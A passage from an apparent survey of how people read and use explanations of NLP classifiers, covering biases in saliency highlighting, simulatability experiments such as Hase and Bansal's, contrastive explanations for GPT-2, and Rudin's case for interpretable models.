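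Colour had by far the strongest influence on ratings. Its curve spans more than ten units, about the distance from the lowest cut point to the highest. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were higher in short sentences and for strongly positive or negative words. A word of the same shade got a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker, and ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

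These other curves each span about one unit or less, and neighbouring cut points are about two units apart, so each feature shifted the average reader by at most about half a rating step. People in this experiment mostly followed the colours, with small distortions, although Schuff and colleagues conclude that people often misinterpret the explanations.

The workers' comments suggest a source of some of the distortions. One worker saw no reason why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3 despite its red background. Schuff and colleagues regard this as a known bias in which people replace a hard question (what mattered to the model?) with an easier one (what matters to me?). But it is not always a mistake, because the workers were asked what they *thought* was important to the model, and someone who doubts an explanation can reasonably weigh it against other beliefs.

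### Which distortions recur

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking AI, again with random colours. They then showed 60 people real integrated-gradients scores for a sentiment classifier and collected 9,000 ratings. Each person saw 50 sentences in each of three displays, so only 3,000 ratings concern ordinary colours.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences. In their experiments, 64 people saw random colours and 36 saw SHAP values for a language model used as a fact checker. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect (p < 0.05) on ratings of ordinary colours.

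| Feature | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in the experiment | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
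| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Word length was the only feature that mattered every time. Some of the isolated effects may be due to chance, since the table contains 40 tests. Strong sentiment, which raised ratings in the first experiment, narrowly missed significance with integrated gradients (p = 0.06).

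Some effects may be larger in particular languages or tasks. In the German experiment, writing a word in all capitals raised its perceived importance by 1.9 units, roughly one rating step, although the estimate is very uncertain. German capitalises all nouns, so its readers see many more capital letters than English readers.

All of these results concern how people read colours, so the age of the classifiers matters less here than in tests of faithfulness.

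### Bars and corrected colours

A long word has a larger coloured background than a short one, which may be why it seems more important. Schuff and colleagues therefore tried showing each word's score as a bar, separate from the text. Every word gets the same amount of space for its bar, and the top and bottom of that space mark the highest and lowest possible scores.

With bars, the effect of word length disappeared, which suggests that it came from the extra colour on long words rather than from a belief that long words carry more meaning. But bars did not remove the effects of word frequency or of a score's rank within its sentence. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed end points to stop people from judging scores relative to each other.

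They also tried correcting the colours in advance. Let $u(s,x)$ be the importance that their statistical model predicts people will perceive for a word with score $s$ and features $x$, such as its length and the length of its sentence. The predicted bias is

$$b=u(s,x)-u(s,x_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a neutral reference word. If $b$ is positive, the procedure lightens the word, and if $b$ is negative, it darkens the word. It goes through the sentence many times in ever smaller steps, because changing one shade changes the ranks of the others. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", for example, it lightens "thanks" and darkens the rest.

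The corrected colours did less well than the bars. Schuff and colleagues count the absence of drift in ratings during the experiment as a success, but the drift with ordinary colours was not significant in this experiment either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to correct. Word length still affected the ratings, though in a different pattern, and the effects of sentence length and sentiment were significant with the corrected colours but not with ordinary colours here. The correction also raised ratings overall by 1.1 units, between half a rating step and a whole one. Because the corrected shades no longer match the scores, anyone who reads colours accurately will get the wrong values.

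A designer may have to choose between bars, which people may read more accurately, and background colours, which they may prefer. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 research articles each, with words highlighted according to a model's attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at 2.6 out of 5 when the display used background colours and 1.8 when it used a bar under each word. They also reported more effort and frustration with bars. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4 in every display. Five people are too few to establish which display readers prefer, and helpfulness ratings do not measure whether the experts read the scores correctly.

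### "New" and "York"

People don't read the words in a sentence one at a time. If an explanation colours "New" and "York" separately, does the colour of "New" change how important "York" seems?

Jacovi and colleagues examined this with the Wikipedia ratings. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit in the sentence and were among the most strongly associated pairs in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences. They then added four terms to the statistical model, one each for left and right neighbours inside and outside a phrase. Each term depends on the rated word's own score and on how far the neighbour's score differs from it. The model kept its other terms, such as word length, so the new ones measure only what the neighbour adds.

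With random colours, neighbouring words had two opposite effects on how important a word seemed. Within a phrase, a word's rating shifted towards its left neighbour, an effect called assimilation. A dark "New" would make a medium-red "York" seem more important, and a pale "New" would make it seem less important. Outside a phrase, neighbours had a contrast effect, so a word seemed less important next to a darker word.

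Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, plots the fitted effects in enough detail to read off their approximate sizes:

| Neighbour | Range of the effect, random colours | p, random colours | p, SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.038 | 0.49 |
| Right, same phrase | almost constant at 5.03 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
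| Left, no phrase | 4.75 to 5.35 | 0.002 | 0.37 |
| Right, no phrase | 4.9 to 5.2 | 0.049 | 0.06 |

The largest effect spans about one unit. In the 2022 experiments, one rating step was between 1.3 and 2.3 units wide. If the scale is similar here, even an extreme change in the colour of "New" would move the rating of "York" by less than one step.

It is also uncertain whether the colour of "New" affects ratings of "York" at all in real explanations. The p-value of 0.038 is not strong evidence when there are four such tests, and it changed to 0.015 and 0.082 in two reruns that defined phrases differently. With SHAP values, the effect of left neighbours vanished and right neighbours in the same phrase mattered instead, so the colour of "York" would affect ratings of "New". That effect was assimilation when the rated word had a low score and contrast when it had a medium one. Jacovi and colleagues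 suggest that the results differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed. The experiments are better evidence that neighbours can influence ratings than of the direction of that influence.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing scores for single words. Giving "New York" one score and one colour would at least remove any effect that the highlighting of one word has on how readers interpret the other. A shared score would do the same for "not good", whose separate scores are hard to interpret for mathematical reasons as well.

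Jacovi and colleagues did not test displays that highlight whole phrases. Neighbouring phrases might still affect each other by contrast, and a phrase has a larger coloured background than a word, which could make it seem more important than its score warrants. Showing each phrase's score as a bar would avoid this size problem. The evidence is stronger for merging words that belong together than for abandoning word-level scores altogether.

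### Guessing a label from the top words

In another kind of experiment, people help to compare explanation methods rather than rate single words. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on BERT classifiers for IMDB film reviews and news articles. From each dataset, they chose 100 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Workers saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 top-scoring words of a text, with dots in place of the others. They then said whether the review was positive or negative, or which of four topics the article was about, or answered "I don't know".

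Five workers judged each version. It counted as recognisable if the true label got more votes than any other answer. If $p_{jk}$ is the share of texts that were recognisable from the top $k$ words of method $j$, the method's score is

$$s_j=\sum_k w_k\,p_{jk},$$

where the weight $w_k$ is larger for the values of $k$ at which workers did worse on average. For film reviews, the result for 5 words counts about 30% more than the result for 40. The scores, in per cent, were:

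| Method | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |

A score of 82 for integrated gradients therefore means that people could usually work out the true label from the words it ranked highest, not that they rated the method 82 out of 100. Random words score below 50 on film reviews, even though there are only two labels, because ties and "I don't know" count as failures.

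LIME did slightly worse than random words on both datasets. Lu and colleagues suggest that some methods do badly because they score embeddings rather than words, but this explanation fits LIME poorly because LIME is designed to delete whole words. They ran all the methods with the default settings of a software package, so LIME may have used too few samples. In earlier results they collected for comparison, also from BERT on film reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of all the methods. Those tests may favour LIME because they also delete words. The two rankings can both be right, because one measures what a person can infer from the words and the other measures how the model responds when the words are removed.

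More highlighted words did not always help, since a single word can change the apparent meaning of all the others. In 28 of the 100 film reviews, workers recognised the label from a smaller set of integrated gradients' top words but not from a larger one. For LIME, this happened in 54 reviews.

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with texts that the classifiers had labelled wrongly. Recognition fell for every method, and also for random words, from 46% to 15% for news articles with five words shown. They take the fall for the explanation methods as a sign that the explanations correctly reveal the classifiers' mistakes, but the fall for random words suggests that these texts were probably harder to recognise in any case. It is also unclear what a good score would be here, because if an explanation shows why a model chose the wrong label, its top words should lead people towards that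 label and away from the true one.

### What annotators are told to mark

Researchers can also measure plausibility by having people mark the important words in a text and checking how well an explanation matches. The result depends on what people think "important" means. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, crowdworkers marked words in 100 short film-review sentences under seven different instructions, with three workers per sentence. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For each sentence, the researchers compared an explanation's top words with all three sets of marks and kept the highest kappa. These are the averages for four of the instructions:

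| Instruction | Share of words marked | Integrated gradients | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Mark words whose removal would make you less confident | 21% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Mark supporting parts (with examples of single words) | 36% | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Mark supporting parts (with examples of whole phrases) | 45% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

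With the same classifier, sentences and word scores, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient when workers had to imagine removing each word, but worse under the other three instructions. A benchmark that does not report its instructions can therefore favour a method without anyone noticing. With only 100 sentences, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise, but integrated gradients ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 across the instructions, which is a larger difference than most of the gaps between methods that such benchmarks are meant to detect.

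The choice of workers matters too. In a similar task with common-sense questions, the researchers at first accepted anyone whose approval rate for past work was above 80%. About 17% of these workers' submissions had no words marked, although the researchers had warned in the instructions that they would reject such submissions. For the comparison of instructions, they selected reliable workers by hand.

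### Why a high rating is not evidence of faithfulness

People who judge an explanation usually see a text, a label and some highlights, but not how the model responds to other texts. Suppose two classifiers give a review the same label for different reasons, and readers see the same highlights for both. They would rate the highlights the same both times, although the highlights could be faithful to at most one of the classifiers. The same problem affects ratings of models that are interpretable by design.

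Lu and colleagues' scores show which methods select words that help workers guess the label, but the classifier may have relied on other words. A program could pick words like "poor" and "wonderful" from a dictionary without querying the classifier, and workers would still often guess the right label.

Explanations in full sentences make it even easier to please readers without describing the model. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to evaluate explanations of fake-review detection that either highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation or were written by a language model. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and decision support.

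However, the researchers had first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, and based the language model's instructions on the cues those people mentioned, such as personal detail and a coherent story. Readers would probably like such explanations even if the classifier ignored these cues. Naveed and colleagues object that highlighted words often reflect statistical correlations the classifier has learned, rather than anything people find meaningful. This objection is fair for a shopper deciding whether to believe a review, but a developer checking the classifier needs to see those correlations.

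## Whether explanations help people predict the model

Asking people to predict what the model will do tests their understanding more directly than ratings or guessed labels do. Participants in the first LIME experiments were given a task easier than this.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and another on a copy with many of the misleading words removed. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowdworkers, 100 in each condition, saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. The explanations were limited to six posts and six words per post. Most workers correctly chose the second classifier, and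 more did so with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time.

It also mattered which posts they saw. Workers did much better when an algorithm picked the posts than when the choice was random. The algorithm gives word $j$ an overall importance of

$$I_j=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |w_{ij}|},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the word's LIME coefficient in post $i$. It then adds one post at a time, always the one whose explanation contributes the most importance from words not yet covered. Once one explanation has included "Posting", another that highlights only "Posting" adds nothing.

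In a second experiment, workers looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words to delete from its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and showed the result to new workers. Three rounds took about 11 minutes and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages. But no group did the same job without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

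Both tasks are easier than predicting a classifier's output. Anyone who knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion can reject a classifier that relies on it. Predicting that classifier's label for a new post also requires knowing how much weight "Posting" has relative to "God" and "belief", and which other words matter.

Even choosing the better of two models is hard when the worse one has no obvious flaw. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, trained two small neural networks on Amazon reviews and stopped training one of them early, which gave F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.90 and 0.81. Crowdworkers saw the top three pieces of evidence from each network and chose the more reasonable network, scoring from $-1$ for a confident wrong answer to $+1$ for a confident right one. They averaged 0.07 with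 the best of the nine explanation methods, $-0.02$ with LIME and 0.02 with random words, and the differences were not significant. On scientific abstracts, where the worse network had learned from only a few narrow subfields, crowdworkers shown phrases chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.24 when both networks were right, but $-0.01$ when both were wrong.

### Two prediction tests, and how to spoil one

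In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output after an edit. For example, someone might learn that the model calls "Not good. Kind staff." negative, and then have to predict its label for "Good. Kind staff." In either test, the benefit of an explanation is

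$$\Delta=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without them}.$$

Showing people an explanation of the same output they have to predict can easily spoil a forward test, a problem called leakage. In the toy review, the integrated-gradients scores add up to $-1$, so the label must be negative. Completeness guarantees that this works for every review once the baseline's score is known, so a person could get every answer right by adding the scores and still be unable to predict the label of a review shown without them. LIME's display can leak the answer even more directly, because it may include the predicted probability. *Proto-lm* (2023) has a condition in which annotators see the model's decision itself before trying to reproduce it.

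Leakage also limits what one can conclude from another experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. People saw only the top three pieces of evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the class. On the same scale from $-1$ to $+1$, LIME scored 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, against 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. It scored 0.64 even on texts the network had misclassified, so people usually guessed the network's wrong answer. LIME's words clearly indicate the predicted class, but LIME selects them for that reason. The task does not test whether people could predict the network's label for a text without LIME's selection of words.

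(Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave LIME 5,000 samples per explanation, which may be why it did so much better than in Lu and colleagues' similar task, though the classifiers also differed.)

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent leakage. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. The new inputs never came with explanations. In the counterfactual test, people predicted the model's output on edited inputs twice, the second time with explanations of the original inputs.

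People could also predict the model's output well by giving the true label, since the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, and edits that changed its prediction half the time. They required an answer for every input, so that a method could not gain by explaining only a few easy cases.

The text task used single sentences from film reviews and a neural network with 81% accuracy. The tabular task used census records and a network that predicted, with 83% accuracy, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. There were five kinds of explanation:

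- LIME, with five features and their weights.
- Anchor, which gives a rule such as "if this word is present, the prediction will very probably stay the same".
- Decision boundary, which shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction.
- Prototype, a separate classifier that compares the input with typical cases and shows the closest one.
- A composite of the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three and tested ten again on a different task and method, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

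| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
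| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and no method clearly helped with text. LIME's interval for text runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but could have missed a smaller, useful one. The two significant results, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.032, are not very secure either, because about one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

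Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but people were also seeing the examples and answering the questions for the second time. This repetition can't have helped much with text, where the average change was under two points.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.8, although it improved prediction accuracy by only one point. In the counterfactual text test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were little use for identifying which explanations helped.

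### Why text was harder

In one test example, the model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks". The edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", kept both positive words, so a reader could infer that the label would stay positive, and it did. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five out of six answers were correct, up from three.

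The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model also judged positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had given all five of its words weights below 0.04, and nearly all of its score came from an intercept of 0.91, so its explanation gave no indication that these edits would matter. Anchor's rule depended on "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the edit. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no method improved on the first round.

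More generally, LIME's coefficients estimate the effect of removing a word, but the edits in this test replace words. The explanation has no coefficient for a new word such as "devoid", so the reader has to guess how the model treats it. Forward simulation has the same problem, because a new review consists mostly of words that did not appear in the 16 explanations. Census records all have the same variables, so people can apply what they learn about education or age in one case to the next, which may be why LIME did better on that data.

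Hase and Bansal add that some participants struggled to remember what they had learned, because they could not look back at the examples while answering. Many of the edited sentences were also unlike anything a reviewer would write. Better memory aids and more natural edits might have produced larger gains.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"

A generative model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which makes its output harder to explain than a choice between two labels. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient × input mostly highlights "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying".

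Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model predicted a target token $y_t$ instead of a chosen alternative $y_f$, called the foil. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the model's output for token $y$ given the text $x$. Their contrastive version of gradient × input is

$$S^*_{GI}(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}\bigl[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\bigr]\cdot x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$. The version that erases a token, by setting its embedding to zero, is

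$$S^*_E(x_i)=\bigl[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_t\mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]-\bigl[q(y_f\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x_{\neg i})\bigr],$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the text with token $i$ erased. Suppose erasing "from" lowers the outputs for "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, while erasing "dog" lowers them by 3 and 0.5. Then "from" scores 0 and "dog" scores 2.5. The only change from the ordinary methods is in the target score, which is now the difference between two outputs. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" does explain "barking" instead of "crying", while "stop" explains "barking" instead of "walking".

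To see whether this helps people, they recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, such as "black" and "green" or "has" and "have", and chose the word that GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. GPT-2 was right half the time. The study collected 4,000 answers in all:

| Explanation | All | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
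|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrastive explanations raised accuracy by about three to four points over no explanation, but only about 1.5 over ordinary explanations. Yin and Neubig count the second difference as significant, but the p-value was 0.050. Their regression shows an improvement on sentences where GPT-2 was right and a slight loss where it was wrong, whereas the raw averages in their table show the reverse. When GPT-2 was wrong, people's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, even with the best explanations.

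The students saw the explanation of each prediction while they were trying to guess it, so the explanation may have given away the answer. Yin and Neubig argue that this matters less for highlights, which do not reveal the output in any obvious way. But anyone who knows what dogs do can use a contrastive highlight on "dog" to choose "barking" over "crying", without learning anything about GPT-2 that would help with the next sentence. If the explanations did give away answers, the students made little use of them, since accuracy rose by so few points. The results are best read as evidence that contrastive highlights make an individual prediction slightly easier to recognise.

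### How accurate do highlights have to be?

If explanations barely help, the explanations may be unfaithful or people may be unable to use them. These two causes are hard to distinguish with a real language model, because nobody knows exactly what a perfectly faithful explanation would highlight. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in March 2026 by using artificial time series and a simulated classifier.

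Each series was a random line of 200 points with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 30 of them. The random line had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the highlight to find the added one. A correct highlight showed where to look but not which class to choose. To make highlights less correct, Baer and colleagues moved them sideways so that they covered only part of the added peak or valley.

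| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy | Difference from full overlap (95% interval) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to +1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make no difference, but a steady decline would look much the same. Participants' accuracy fell by similar amounts when correctness dropped from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%. At 70%, their accuracy was already so close to the 50% expected from guessing that it had little further to fall.

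The averages also combine two very different groups. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern that determined the class. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. People's sense that they understood the AI fell much less than their accuracy. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% at full overlap.

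The percentages from time series can't be assumed to hold for text. An attribution for a review can be wrong about scattered words, which is a different error from shifting one block sideways. Readers' own knowledge could also help them reject a wrong highlight, or lead them to believe one because it looks sensible. With both kinds of data, though, readers can probably know which parts of the input a model uses without knowing how it uses them. Highlights on "not" and "good", for example, do not tell a reader that the first word reverses the effect of the second. The experiment had no condition without highlights, so it can't show how much even the correct ones helped.

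### Language models in place of readers

Studies with people are slow, and much of the work from 2026 uses another model in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's outputs, and measures how much more accurate it becomes with explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question, and the answer of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then asked it to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage.

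Naming the token that MExGen ranked most important in the passage changed prediction accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points across three models. Naming the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. Much of this benefit may come from help with the reading task rather than insight into a particular model, which would weaken the case for sentence-level explanations. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the *other* models' answers, its accuracy still rose by about three quarters as much. When Hong and Roth trained a small model on the explanations, only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently.

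Models are also doubtful substitutes for people here. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both on edited yes/no questions, using explanations that language models had written of their own answers. The explanations raised a strong judge model's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30. For 28 people predicting GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. A judge's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time. The judges could decline to guess, which may explain part of the difference in gains.

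The participants' comments suggest how people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the edited question, for example that school lunch programmes cover only eligible pupils. In other cases a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

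## Post-hoc explanations compared with inherently interpretable models

If people learn so little from explanations of opaque models, one response is to use interpretable models instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for this in fields such as criminal justice and medicine. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to people, such as a short list of if-then rules.

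### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a more complicated model does not necessarily predict better, as many people assume it must, at least when the data are structured and have meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts about as well. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

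Rudin then argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and nobody knows which. It can also match the model's predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call a model like ProPublica's a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation.

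Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows almost identical heat maps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Some token attributions have the same defect. In a classifier with two labels, the probabilities sum to one, so each token's gradient has the same length for "positive" as for "negative".

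Her last two premises concern how people use a model. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious can't tell how much to adjust a black-box score, and may not realise that COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime. Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, about 73% of forms will contain an error. Adding an explanation model gives developers two models to debug.

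The claim that explanations must be wrong fits surrogates better than token attributions, which can be incomplete without being false. In the toy review "Not good. Kind staff.", leave-one-out gives "good" a score of $-2$. This score is exactly correct for the formula $2b-4ab+c$, although it can't replace the formula. Rudin's complaint about missing detail is harder to answer, since the experiments on prediction suggest that people often need the details that highlights leave out.

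The premise about accuracy is weaker for text, which has no ready-made features like age. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, a model that only adds up word weights can come within two percentage points of BERT. But no such model can write a summary or hold a conversation. For those tasks, the alternative to explaining an opaque network is to redesign it to be interpretable.

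### Linear word models

A linear word model computes its score as

$$f(x)=w_0+\sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, or the word's TF-IDF value. The explanation is the list of products $w_jx_j$. It is faithful by construction because the model does nothing except add these products together. The weights are also the same in every text, so what a reader learns about "kind" in one review applies to the next.

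But the model can't represent how words change each other's meaning. Its best approximation of the toy formula is $1-2a+c$, the fit that LIME found with equal weights, which is off by 1 on every score. Adding the pair "not good" as a feature would fix this example, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs.

A linear word model can also be hard to understand. Rudin often recommends sparse models for structured data, arguing that people can handle only about seven things at once. A word model may have thousands of weights, and the score for a single review may depend on a hundred of them.

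### Editing hotel reviews to fool a model

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people learn anything from the weights of a linear model, and compared these weights with post-hoc explanations of BERT. The linear model distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 87.8% accuracy, and BERT did so with 89.8%. People are only about 60% accurate on this task, so participants had few firm beliefs of their own to confuse with the model's behaviour.

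The 173 participants were crowdworkers, each assigned to one model and one kind of explanation. They worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed the model's label. They then saw the answer and had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its label. They could rephrase the text or change irrelevant details, such as "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change the guest's experience of the hotel. The model's output updated as they typed.

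During training, the researchers highlighted words according to the explanation. They showed no explanations during testing, which prevented leakage. A test review followed every two training reviews, because participants in Hase and Bansal's earlier study had struggled to remember what they had learned. The control groups could also edit the reviews and watch the output, but they never saw an explanation. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so even the control groups had many chances to learn by experimenting.

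The results were as follows. Guessing covers both phases, since people always guessed before seeing any explanation of the review.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Labels flipped, training | Labels flipped, test | Confidence reduction, training | Confidence reduction, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
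| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same weights plus cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved guessing, and every group stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. People who saw the linear model's own weights gained an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from $-2.1$ to $+6.7$. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful and still leave people unable to predict the model's output. To guess a label, a reader has to combine the effects of all the words, whereas an editor only needs to know a few words that push the score in the right direction. Arora and colleagues also cite an experiment on property prices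 in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

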